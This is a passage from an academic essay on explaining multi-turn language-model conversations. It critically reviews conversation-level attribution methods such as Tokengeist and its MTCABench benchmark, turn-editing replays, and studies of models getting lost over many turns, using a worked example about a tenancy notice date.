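We can repair the premise by saying that a reply depends only on the text the model actually received, the model version, the settings, and chance. This is close to true by definition, but an explanation then has to start from a record that the person asking for it may not have.

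### Taking earlier replies as given

If we have that record, we can explain A2 from U1, A1 and U2, and will probably find that the letter gives 31 July because the date appears in A1 and U2. This explanation is correct, and for some purposes it is enough. But the model also wrote A1, and the explanation takes A1 as given, while someone asking about a mistake would want it explained.

Giving A1 its own explanation, as the defender of the argument will suggest, helps only if we know which attribute of A1 to explain. An account of why A1 was brief and polite would not help us understand the letter. We know to explain the rule about notice only because we have seen what the user and the model later did with it. Someone who explained the two replies separately could explain each one well and still miss the connection between them.

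### Outcomes that belong to no single reply

Premise 3, that a conversation is nothing but its turns, is hard to deny as a statement about what a conversation contains, but it does not imply that every fact about a conversation is a fact about one of its turns.

*StateWise* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions that change during a chat, counts a conversation as successful only if every reply obeys all the instructions in force and none goes back to following an instruction the user has withdrawn. If a model meets this standard in 95 per cent of its replies, independently of one another, only about 60 per cent of its ten-reply conversations succeed (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Explaining the reply that broke the rule may be enough to explain why one particular conversation failed. But the 40 per cent failure rate, in a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, is mostly due to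 the length of the conversations, which no explanation of a single reply would show.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, make a similar case for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools. They argue that the whole run needs explaining, since it succeeds or fails through a sequence of decisions. On an ordinary classification task, LIME and a method based on Shapley values ranked the inputs stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On the agent tasks, these methods showed which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but did not reliably show which rule a particular failed run had broken. A language model that read each run's log without knowing the outcome located such violations more consistently. Losing track of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs.

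This is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. The attribution scores concerned broad behaviours across many runs, not the words behind each step, so the comparison does not test whether a careful explanation of every step would have found the fault. Chaduvula and colleagues make a more useful conceptual point, that scores for single steps need some mechanism for composing them into an account of the run. The three premises don't include one.

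### Chaining the explanations and modelling the user

A defender can answer these objections by linking the explanations. We start from the date in A2, find that it depends on A1 and U2, explain the relevant part of A1 from U1, and continue until we reach text the language model did not write. For each user turn in the chain, we add a model of how this user responds to what they read.

*Tokengeist* automates the first half of this plan by tracing each assistant turn back to earlier turns. It treats user turns as outside input and stops when it reaches one. In the flat conversation, that rule could end the search too early. By default, the method keeps only turns that score at least 85 per cent as high as the strongest one. If the date in U2 scored much higher than A1, the trace would drop A1 and give the user as the source of 31 July. But the user supplied the date only after reading it in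 A1, and tracing U2 back to A1 requires the user's factor in the product.

Adding that factor is difficult. Tennenholtz and colleagues study simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person to test a chat system. Developers often build one by giving each user a label such as "easily frustrated", based on a complete recorded chat, and training the simulator to write messages that fit the label. But the recorded system may have caused the frustration with unhelpful answers. The label then describes the system's behaviour as well as the user's, and a simulator that follows it will act frustrated even when a better system does everything right.

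In their worked example, a user makes a vague request, receives one of two recommendations, and either buys or leaves. The good recommendation leads to a purchase 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent. The recorded system chose between them at random, so half of its users bought something and are labelled "buyer". A developer then tests a new system that always gives the good recommendation. Real users would buy 80 per cent of the time, but the simulated users still buy 50 per cent of the time, because half of them received the label "buyer" before the conversation began.

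The errors also grow with the length of the conversation. To correct a simulated conversation for the change of system, we would have to multiply one ratio for each exchange. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if every ratio has a variance of at least η, the variance of the product over T exchanges is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is 1.6 after 10 exchanges and 5.7 after 20.

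In their view, a sound model of the user either starts from traits fixed before the chat, such as low patience, or re-estimates the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far. They also propose training the simulator for the specific system under test. Their aim is reliable testing, but the same concern applies to explanation. We haven't explained why a user left by calling them impatient if our only evidence of impatience is that they left.

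The defender's answer saves part of the argument, since it uses only the model's replies, the user's messages and the way software assembles the input. But the defender concedes that explaining the replies covers only some of these, that we have to choose what to explain in each reply in light of later replies, and that part of the explanation is about a person. Evidence for that part has to come from people, however well we understand the model.

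### Six units of explanation

Much of the disagreement goes away once we say what we want to explain. It could be a span, which is a stretch of text inside a turn, such as "31 July" in the letter, or a whole turn, such as the letter itself. The argument is more or less right for both, because single-output methods were made to explain them.

*BayesBench* (2026) tracks how a model's judgement changes between turns. The test gives the model the details of a social situation one at a time and, after each one, adds a multiple-choice question about whether somebody behaved badly. It records the probability the model assigns to "in the wrong", then leaves the question out of the history so that it can't influence later turns. In one version, a fixed "Noted." follows each detail, so any shift comes from the details. In another, the model gives advice to a simulated user, and its own earlier advice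 may contribute to the shift. We could do the same in the flat conversation by asking after each turn whether the user has to leave by 31 July. If the probability of "yes" jumped after A1 and hardly moved after U2, we would know that the date became settled at A1.

Schneider wants an explanation of an interaction to cover both how the conversation unfolded (the whole path) and how it ended (the outcome).

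The largest unit to explain is a pattern across many conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares early and late turns for six models. A measure of counter-evidence fell in all six, for example from 0.189 to 0.003 for Claude Haiku and from 0.242 to 0.084 for Grok 4.1. Concessions became rarer in five models and slightly more common in Claude Haiku. A late reply without counter-evidence looks ordinary, so nobody would notice the decline by reading just one.

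The table lists the evidence needed for each unit. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A replay means editing a recorded conversation at one point and regenerating what follows.

| Unit | Input and probabilities | Activations | Replays | User behaviour and testimony | Samples of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
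| Turn | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful, to see what else the model might have written |
| Change between turns | Needed at both points | Helpful at both points | Needed to name a cause | Needed if the user changed | Helpful |
| Whole path | Needed for every reply | Helpful at turning points | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Outcome | Needed for the replies that led to it | Seldom helpful | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
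| Pattern over many conversations | Helpful | Helpful | Needed to name a cause | Needed if the pattern involves users | Needed |

Replays can be difficult to run on commercial models. If a developer edits an early turn on Claude Fable 5.1 and sends the model's later reasoning unchanged, the interface rejects the request for newer accounts unless the developer chooses to drop that reasoning. Anthropic applies this rule to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If the reasoning is dropped, a replay that keeps the later assistant turns differs from the original in both the edit and the missing reasoning. A fair comparison would require removing the reasoning from the unedited version too.

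### Four cases

Suppose first that the rule in A1 is wrong and the letter copies the resulting date. A single-output explanation is enough to show why the letter says 31 July, but tracing the mistake to its source also takes an explanation of A1 and a link between the two. Copying of this kind may be common. *EmoTrace* (2026) describes a system for emotional-support conversations that did better than several others whose accuracy fell steadily from the first turn to the eighth, as the paper counts turns. The paper attributes this fall to errors that those systems carried forward in the wording of the history. The EmoTrace system instead works from an explicit record of earlier decisions, and it was 7.3 points ahead of one rival by the eighth turn. The decline alone would be poor evidence of copying, since later turns may simply be harder, but the smaller decline with an explicit record makes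 the explanation more believable.

Suppose the assistant says in A1 that the notice ends on 31 July, and much later says that it ends on 10 July. Neither reply contains the contradiction by itself, but a single-output explanation of the later one is nearly enough if we ask the contrastive question of why it gives 10 July rather than 31 July. If A1 was still in the input, attribution may show which later message outweighed it. If software had already removed A1, a record of the input would show this, but attribution scores would not, because they only cover text that is present.

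We would still not know whether the late reply was a mistake. The user may have written in the meantime that the lease counts notice from the day itself. Every scripted conversation in *StateWise* includes at least one instruction that the user amends or withdraws, and half also contain an unrelated request before the user returns to the task. When an instruction has changed, a late reply that differs from an early one can be correct, and following the old instruction would be the error. To tell whether a different reply is correct or mistaken, we have to follow the instructions across the whole chat.

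Single-output explanation is less suited to a slow change of tone. If the user asks for formal replies at the start and the tenth reply is chatty, attribution may well trace its tone to the ninth reply, which was nearly as chatty, and the ninth's tone to the eighth. Each explanation could be right, but none would explain why the tone moved in one direction. To explain that, we have to examine the change over the whole stretch.

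*DIAL* (2026) offers some evidence on such changes. It combined ten requests into one conversation of ten exchanges and gave an instruction about the content of the replies only once. By the tenth exchange, the instruction alone had an overall score of 0.25, while DIAL's own method, which adjusts the model's internal state at every token, scored 0.75. *DIAL* attributes the instruction's declining effect to the model paying less attention to it as the conversation gets longer, and the result fits this explanation. But DIAL's method also weakened, scoring 0.65 lower over the second to tenth exchanges than on the same requests asked separately. Since the adjustment continued at every token, something else in the growing history probably contributed. Determining whether it was the model's earlier replies, the user's messages or just the length would require varying them separately and generating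 the conversation again.

In the last case, the user reads A1 and closes the window. There is no later reply for a single-output explanation to explain, or for chaining to trace back from. In the product of probabilities, this event belongs to P(q₂ | h₁, r₁), provided we count "no further message" as one of the user's moves. One user might leave because they doubt the rule and another because they have the date they wanted, but the transcript would be the same.

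## Tracing a statement back through earlier turns

To link the explanations of separate replies, we have to find which earlier turns a statement came from. Jessica Tang, Shraddha Barke and Sharad Agarwal propose a procedure for this in *Tokengeist* and call the task multi-turn context attribution. The procedure explains a span in one of the model's replies with a directed graph. The nodes are turns, and each link leads from a turn to an earlier one it depends on. The links should eventually lead back to user or system turns, where information entered the conversation from outside.

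In the graph for the date in the letter to the landlord, A2 depends on U2 and A1, which both contain "31 July", and A1 depends on U1, which contains "two months" and "10 May". This chain is the date's provenance and shows that "31 July" first appeared in A1, where the model worked it out from what the user had said.

A1 gets 31 July only by assuming that notice counts from the first of the next month, so the graph is less complete than it looks. If we make that rule the target, the search finds no earlier source for it, because U1 is the only turn before A1 and contains nothing about when notice starts to count.

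Tang and colleagues tell their test-data annotators to assign no source to a statement that no earlier turn supports. They treat an assistant's claims about company policy the same way, because the policy is not part of the recorded conversation. A statement without a source may therefore be something the model made up, learned in training, or read in a system prompt that the transcript omits. The graph for the date does not show this problem, because both of the user's figures have a source.

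### Why flat attribution stops early

Flat attribution of the letter would probably give A1 and U2 high scores and U1 a very low one. Tang and colleagues call this pattern provenance collapse, in which the attribution stops at the nearest assistant turn that restated the information and doesn't reach the turn where it originated. Their explanation is that the restatement already contains the relevant information from the earlier turns, so attending to them again would add little.

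Once A1 contains the finished date, deleting "10 May" from U1 would probably leave the letter unchanged. If so, a low score for U1 is correct as a measure of the deletion's effect. It misleads only readers who take it as evidence of where the date came from.

Something similar happens within a single reply when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B find several items scattered through a long text, sometimes answering directly and sometimes after written reasoning. For correct answers only, they measured the share of relevant input tokens that an attribution method ranked in its top 10 per cent, excluding the model's own words from the ranking. The share was 26 per cent for direct answers and 9 per cent after reasoning. Collapse can therefore happen without separate turns, and it seems likely wherever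 a model works from text it has already written.

The remedy in both settings is recursion, which means explaining the intermediate text as well. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give a simple way to add up the results. They scale the scores behind each generated piece of text so that none is negative and they sum to 1. The total share of a source is then the sum over all paths that lead to it, with the scores along each path multiplied together. Suppose A2 depends on U2 with a score of 0.6, on A1 with 0.3 and on U1 with 0.1, and A1 depends only on U1. The total share of U1 is

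0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4,

compared with the 0.1 it gets from flat attribution.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on mathematics, question-answering and fact-listing tasks by removing the highest-scoring sentences from the prompt and recording how fast the probability of the original output fell. The recursive version did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 11 per cent on two of the datasets and 16 per cent on the third. This is useful evidence for recursion because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about the right sources. However, each task used a single prompt, with no person replying in between. The method also sets negative scores to zero, so a message that made the output less likely, such as a user's doubt about a date, would disappear from the graph. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction and don't claim it shows the model's internal computation.

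### The search step by step

Tokengeist needs a transcript, a target and a scorer, which can be any attribution method. With the default settings, the search runs as follows:

1. Score every sentence that comes before the target.
2. Give each turn the highest score among its sentences.
3. Keep the three highest-scoring turns and link the target to them.
4. Stop at any user or system turn. From a tool result, add a link with a fixed score of 1 to the assistant turn that called the tool, without running the scorer. Continue from that turn, and from any other assistant turn, by making it the new target and returning to step 1.
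5. Go no further than eight links from the original target.
6. Remove the weak links, keeping only those that score at least 85 per cent as high as the strongest.

If the search reaches the same turn by two routes, it adds a second link to that turn instead of copying it. Tang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a five-turn conversation about a refund. The search goes from the final statement to an earlier assistant turn, then to a tool result, then to the call that produced it, and finally to the user's request, where it stops.

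In the flat conversation, suppose the highest sentence scores for the date in A2 are 0.30 for U2, 0.28 for A1 and 0.06 for U1. The cut-off is 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255, so the search keeps the links to U2 and A1. It stops at U2 because a user wrote it. It continues from A1 and finds U1, the only turn left.

When the target is the rule in A1, U1 is again the only earlier turn, so it gets the highest score, whatever that score is. The cut-off is relative to the highest score, so the link to U1 is kept, and the graph shows the user's first message as the source of a rule that the message doesn't contain. With these defaults, the method has no obvious way to indicate that a statement has no source, so someone has to read the linked turn to check.

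In the third step of the procedure, the target is a whole turn from the second round on, because Tang and colleagues leave recursion on single sentences to future work. This does no harm in A1, which is one sentence long. But if A1 had also explained how to clean the oven, the search could have wrongly added the sources of that advice to the provenance of the date.

The number of scoring runs can grow as kᵈ, where k is the number of turns kept at each step and d is the maximum depth. With the defaults of k = 3 and d = 8, that is 6,561 runs. In practice, most paths soon reach a user turn. Tang and colleagues used two datasets, and the graphs contained about 7 turns on average in the first and about 18 in the second. With plain attention as the scorer, a trace took 0.6 seconds on the first dataset and 1.2 seconds on the second, three to four times as long as flat attribution. ContextCite requires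 64 runs of the model for each scoring step, and a trace using it on the second dataset took 70 seconds on average and 817 seconds at worst.

### Results on MTCABench

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a set of 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations. Each target comes with a gold graph, the reference answer they use to score a method. The conversations come from two existing collections, and the assistant calls tools in both. ConFETTI contributes 109 human-written dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels or dealing with insurance. TauBench contributes 576 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, with GPT-4.1 as the assistant. Gold graphs are on average 3.6 links deep for ConFETTI and 6.9 for TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

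Source recall is the share of original sources that a method finds. Across four small open models, flat attention found 11 to 38 per cent of them, and recursive attention found 82 to 94 per cent. Recall doesn't penalise a method for naming too many turns, so the main measure is Edge F1. This is the F1 score applied to links, where a link is correct only if it joins the right two turns.

Recursion scores higher on Edge F1 partly because of how the metric is defined. A flat method returns only links that start at the target. If the gold graph is a simple chain of n links, a flat method that makes no mistakes finds one of them. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1), which is 50 per cent for a chain of three links and 25 per cent for a chain of seven. Flat attention scored 38.4 on ConFETTI and 18.8 on TauBench. Many gold graphs branch, so these ceilings are only a rough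 guide, but they suggest that flat attention scores badly mainly because the test requires links that a flat method does not return. Source recall is a fairer comparison because it gives a flat method credit for naming a distant source directly.

The results by type of dependency fit this reading. Flat methods did well when a target depended directly on its sources. On chained dependencies, which make up 85 per cent of the ConFETTI targets and 92 per cent of those from TauBench, flat methods stayed below 35 on Edge F1, while the recursive version reached 70. Targets with several original sources were the hardest, and on these flat attention scored 23 and the recursive version 52.

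The recursion and the fixed link from each tool result to its call could each explain the improvement. To separate their effects, Tang and colleagues added the link to flat attribution without recursion. The table gives the averages over the four models, with attention as the scorer.

| | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
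| Flat attention | 38.4 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 15.4 |
| Flat attention with tool links | 56.7 | 30.4 | 52.0 | 16.2 |
| Full recursive search | 70.3 | 52.5 | 91.9 | 86.9 |

The tool links account for more than half of the gain in Edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. They were bound to help, because under the annotation instructions a tool result depends only on the call that triggered it, and the method adds exactly that link. For source recall, recursion accounts for most of the gain on ConFETTI and nearly all of it on TauBench. But recursion can't make up for a poor scorer. With AttnTrace, another attention-based method, the full search reached an Edge F1 of only 20.8 on TauBench.

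Flat attention misses a larger share of sources as depth (the number of links) increases, even when distance (the number of turns in between) is similar. Tang and colleagues grouped sources by both measures to check whether distance alone could explain the misses. Among ConFETTI sources five to nine turns back, flat attention found 39.7 per cent of those one link away, 20.6 per cent of those two or three links away and 7.7 per cent of the deeper ones.

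They also claim that distance matters far less than depth, but their figures don't clearly support this. Among ConFETTI sources one link away, recovery fell from 65.0 per cent within four turns of the target to 31.8 per cent at ten turns or more. They compare this with a drop from 65.0 per cent to zero as depth increased among sources within four turns. But sources four or more links deep rarely lie that close to the target, and in a note to the same results they describe such a group of 15 as too small to interpret. For sources two or three links deep, the drop is from 65.0 to 29.9 per cent, about the same as for distance. Recursive attention handled both distance and depth well, finding at least 86.8 per cent of the ConFETTI sources in every group.

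### How much the gold graphs can tell us

Language models produced nearly all of the gold graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the targets, and it and three later GPT models each drew a graph for every target. A program chose among the results by majority vote, and a person decided 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn each graph. The program also rejected graphs with formal defects, such as a quotation that doesn't occur in the turn it cites. Such defects appeared in 18.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's first attempts and in none of the released graphs, but a graph without them can still have the wrong links.

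The evidence that the links are right comes mainly from a human review of 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs. Tang and colleagues accepted 95 as correct or as having only minor issues. The three reviewers gave the same verdict on 64 before discussing their judgements, and most of their disagreements were about how serious a defect was. But they were reviewing graphs that a model had already drawn, which makes a missing link easier to overlook than if they had drawn the graphs themselves. The three later models also agreed closely with one another, but they had the same instructions and developer, so they may make the same mistakes.

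The choice of targets also limits the results. GPT-5.4 is instructed to look for concrete facts that it can trace to an earlier turn, and to prefer "an exact ID, date, or quoted value" to a vague phrase. The date in the letter would be an ideal target. Advice, a change of tone or a judgement about somebody's behaviour would rarely qualify, although people often want to know where such things came from.

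Depth is also hard to separate from tool use. Each tool call adds a link from the result to the call and another from the call to the source of its arguments, so conversations with the most tool calls tend to have the deepest graphs. Tang and colleagues attribute the TauBench graphs' greater depth to their longer chains of calls. We can't tell from these results how well the search would do on equally deep chains without tools.

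MTCABench contains no ordinary dialogue without tools. In such dialogue, information often passes back and forth between the person and the assistant, as the date does in the flat conversation, and a search that stops at user turns misses this. The method would probably not score lower on MTCABench as a result, because the benchmark's annotation instructions also stop at user turns.

The model that scores a transcript can also be different from the one that wrote it, so an investigator can trace a conversation with a commercial model whose internal workings they can't access. The scores then reflect how the second model processes the finished text, and the original model may have relied on different turns.

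To see how much this matters, Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant turns in all of the ConFETTI dialogues and 129 TauBench conversations, then trace their own text. Recursion again beat flat attribution with every scorer. With attention as the scorer, for example, Llama's Edge F1 on ConFETTI was 83.0 with recursion and 52.5 without. However, the models reproduced only about half of the recorded tool calls. The researchers kept a target only if the model had written every assistant turn on its path, and the targets they kept had shorter chains than average.

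They also compared the attention weights from a finished transcript with the weights at the moment the model generated the text. For the 36 turns they checked, the two gave identical rankings of the earlier turns, but only when the transcript included the system prompt from the original run. Without it, the three highest-ranked earlier turns were the same for none of the turns in one dataset and 8.3 per cent in the other. Even with the right model, someone who traces a chat from the text visible on the screen could therefore get a different ranking from the one at the time of the reply.

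### Where information came from and what caused the reply

In one ConFETTI dialogue, a user asks the assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects the request to the hotel only. The assistant cancels the flight anyway and reports that the cancellation succeeded. The gold graph links this report to the first request but not to the correction because, under the annotation instructions, evidence the model should have followed does not count as the source of its mistake.

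The graph correctly traces the idea of cancelling the flight to the first request. But the user probably wants to know why the assistant acted on a request they had withdrawn. The graph would be the same whether the model gave the correction too little weight or misread what "not the flight" referred to.

The provenance of a statement is where its content came from. A cause is something that, had it been different, would have changed the statement or made it less likely. The two often coincide, but a turn can be a cause without supplying any content. Suppose the system prompt in the flat conversation had included an instruction to answer immediately and never ask questions. That instruction might well be why A1 contains an assumed rule instead of a question about the lease, but it contains nothing about notice periods. The annotation instructions for MTCABench exclude some turns of this kind,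 such as a user's statement of a general goal ("I need to update my address") that doesn't determine any particular value.

A turn can also be part of a statement's provenance but have little effect on it. The date in the letter first appeared in A1, but removing A1 alone hardly changes it because U2 repeats the date.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes sources that support a text from training data that contributed to producing it. Supporting sources stay the same if a different model produces the same text, and so do the gold graphs in MTCABench. The instructions define a dependency as content that was "causally necessary" for a later turn, but the annotators only read the transcript. They could judge whether a turn looked necessary but couldn't test this on the model that wrote the reply.

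In one control experiment, *Tokengeist* replaced the attention scores with a measure of how similar two pieces of text are in meaning, which uses nothing from inside the model under study. With recursion, this version found 81.9 per cent of the original sources on ConFETTI and 82.8 per cent on TauBench, not far below attention. It was much worse at finding the links between turns, with an Edge F1 of about 37 on ConFETTI and 15 on TauBench. Since a method with no evidence about causes can find about four out of five sources by comparing texts, high source recall is weak evidence of how the model produced its reply.

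ContextCite comes closer to identifying causes because it computes its scores by deleting sentences. Recursion also raised its Edge F1, from 38.1 to 65.8 on ConFETTI and from 17.1 to 48.6 on TauBench. The individual scores are less certain because a typical ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences and the method tried only 64 combinations of deletions. Trying more combinations would make the scores more precise, but the method would still use the user's messages as recorded, including the date in U2.

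Tang and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores are correlational and that a turn can score high even if removing it wouldn't have changed the answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues that finding out whether a step caused an outcome requires changing the step and seeing whether the outcome changes. A provenance graph can help choose which step to change. For the letter to the landlord, it would point to A1 as the first turn to edit.

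## Measuring what one turn changed later in the conversation

To learn how much A1 affected the letter, we have to edit A1, replay the rest of the conversation and compare the results. Researchers have used such replays mainly to explain why language models do much worse on a task when the user describes it over several turns instead of all at once.

### The same task at once and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) divides each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. One instruction asks how long it will take a boy to accumulate 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Its first shard asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and the others supply the details. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It reads all the shards and the conversation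 so far, picks the shard that fits best and rewords it, revealing at most one per turn. The conversation ends when the tested model gives a correct answer or the user has no shards left. A model can therefore make several attempts at a sharded task but only one at the full instruction.

Despite this advantage, all 15 models did worse with shards on all six tasks, by 39 per cent on average. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a correct database query 93 per cent of the time from the full instruction and 46 per cent of the time from shards. When it received the same shards as a single list, it succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time. Across all models and tasks, performance with the list was 95 per cent of performance with the full instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

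Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and setting, which let them split the loss in two. For the ten scores S of a model on one instruction, from 0 to 100, they define

aptitude = 90th percentile of S,

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

When the models received instructions in shards, aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The paper concludes that the models mostly became less reliable, not less able.

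This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions, because four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. If a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to five, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Separating aptitude from unreliability does show that models can solve many sharded tasks in some runs, and that two runs of the same task can end very differently.

Laban and colleagues propose four causes. Models offer complete answers too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, as the assistant does in A1. They rely too much on their own earlier wrong answers. They give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the ones in between. They also write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. All but the third cause concern text that the model added to the transcript.

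One of their side experiments comes close to testing this. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the shards over several turns. It scored 76.6 when a final user turn repeated all the shards, and 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. So even with all the information in the last message, GPT-4o did 14 points worse after a conversation than without one. Something in the earlier exchanges lowered its score, but this comparison can't show whether it was the model's replies, the user's messages or the length of the transcript.

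In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, dividing an instruction into two shards was enough to produce the effect. The type of task matters more than the length of the conversation. Neither model's performance dropped much when it translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, probably because later sentences rarely require changes to the translation of earlier ones.

### Whether newer models still get lost

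The 15 models are now old, but later tests still show a drop in performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations where the user adds details, revises them or switches to a different request. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30 per cent from the single-turn version. On a programming test, GPT 5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave ten models factual questions in shards and found a smaller drop, with average F1 falling from 0.230 to 0.190.

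*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions that real patients had asked in sequence. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are harder to interpret than those on sharded tasks, because the second question may be harder than the first, whereas a sharded task has the same content as the full one.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sharded tasks from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent by using the model's own single-turn behaviour to teach it how to answer. At least for this small model, much of the loss seems to come from how it handles a conversation rather than from an inability to do the tasks.

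### Replacing the model's earlier replies

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Li group that wrote *Beyond Single-Turn*) tested whether a model's own replies cause the loss. It used 627 instructions from the same six task families and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower with sharded instructions than with full ones by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with full instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest gap.

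They then replaced every assistant turn except the last in the finished sharded conversations with the word "Acknowledged." They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the last reply again. They call this neutralisation. Over 2,973 conversations, it raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

The five gaps average 0.186, so removing everything the model had said recovered only about 15 per cent of the loss. Either the model's earlier replies do little harm, or they do both harm and good, and neutralisation removes both. The detailed results favour the second explanation. Scores rose by 0.223 on the tasks that require calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier draft of the code may well be useful. DeepSeek's average fell by 0.149, while the other four models' averages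 rose. On the pass/fail tasks, neutralisation turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Neutralisation also makes the transcript much shorter, which might help by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched version by 0.068. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for part of the effect, but probably not all of it. A model may also treat a page of repeated acknowledgements differently from a normal reply of the same length.

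In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to real chats. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 compare the answers. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often led to better answers than keeping the full text. Replacing each reply with a placeholder made the answers only modestly worse. In one conversation, the user had received code for a method called UMAP and then asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. When the transcript included the UMAP code, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the t-SNE code and caused a bug. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when the UMAP code was left out.

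### Editing one turn at a time

Replacing all the replies together can't show which one mattered. Li and colleagues therefore developed Turn Surgery, which works as follows:

1. Choose one assistant turn before the last and leave everything before it unchanged.
2. Replace that turn with "Acknowledged."
3. Send the user's next recorded message, and let the model write a new reply to it.
4. Continue until the user's recorded messages run out.
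5. Score the last reply and subtract the score of the original conversation.

They applied it only to conversations that had gone badly. On a pass/fail task, this meant the model succeeded with the full instruction and failed with the shards. On the two tasks with graded scores, it meant the model scored at least 0.10 lower with the shards. Of the 977 conversations that qualified, they chose 237 spread across models and tasks before seeing any results. Editing each eligible turn separately gave 1,440 usable replays.

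In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one edit raised the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, 57.6 per cent of the edits left the score unchanged, 31.5 per cent raised it and 10.8 per cent lowered it. The average effect was a gain of 0.148. The effect had almost no relation to how far the edited turn was from the end of the conversation, so checking the most recent replies first would be a poor way to find the influential ones.

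Of the 151 conversations with a helpful edit, 100 had more than one. If we take these results at face value, it is often wrong to look for a single turn that ruined the conversation, because neutralising any one of several turns would have improved the outcome.

### How many of the improvements could be luck

The results may overstate the benefit of the edit because Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly. On a pass/fail task, a replay of a failed conversation can only fail again or succeed, so the average effect cannot be negative, and any chance variation between runs will look like a benefit of the edit.

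They also tried about six edits per conversation. Suppose none of the edits did anything, and every replay of a failed conversation had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding anyway. The probability of at least one success in six attempts would be

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

Of the pass/fail conversations, 48.4 per cent had a successful edit. A 10 per cent chance of success is plausible even though Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Laban and colleagues also set it to zero, for both the tested model and the simulated user, and the best and worst runs of a sharded task still differed by around 30 points on average.

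The 63.7 per cent figure also combines two very different results. Of the 157 conversations on pass/fail tasks, 76 had a helpful edit. The other 75 conversations with a helpful edit must have come from the 80 with graded scores, which is 94 per cent of them. On graded tasks, a slightly different wording can change the score, so at least one of six new versions will usually score higher than the original. Disregarding score changes of 0.01 or less only lowers the number from 75 to 72, but random changes in wording can easily shift the score by more than that.

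Li and colleagues checked whether the effects were repeatable. In each of 60 conversations, they reran the edit with the largest effect twice. In 43 of the 60, the edit fell into the same category (helped, harmed or made no difference) in all three runs. The other 17 edits changed category, although the edit and the settings were the same. The consistency of the 43 is some evidence against pure luck, since an edit with a 10 per cent chance of success would succeed in two further runs only 1 per cent of the time. However, the 43 may include conversations in which even the largest effect was zero.

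The bigger problem is that the check repeats only the edited version. Li and colleagues report no rerun of the unedited conversation. Some of the recorded failures may have been unlucky runs of conversations that usually succeed. In such a case, an edit could appear to help three times in a row without having any effect. The fair comparison is between

P(success | edited turn, rest regenerated) and P(success | original turn, rest regenerated),

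with the same number of runs for both. The recorded score is only one draw from the second distribution, and for these conversations it is a draw selected for being bad.

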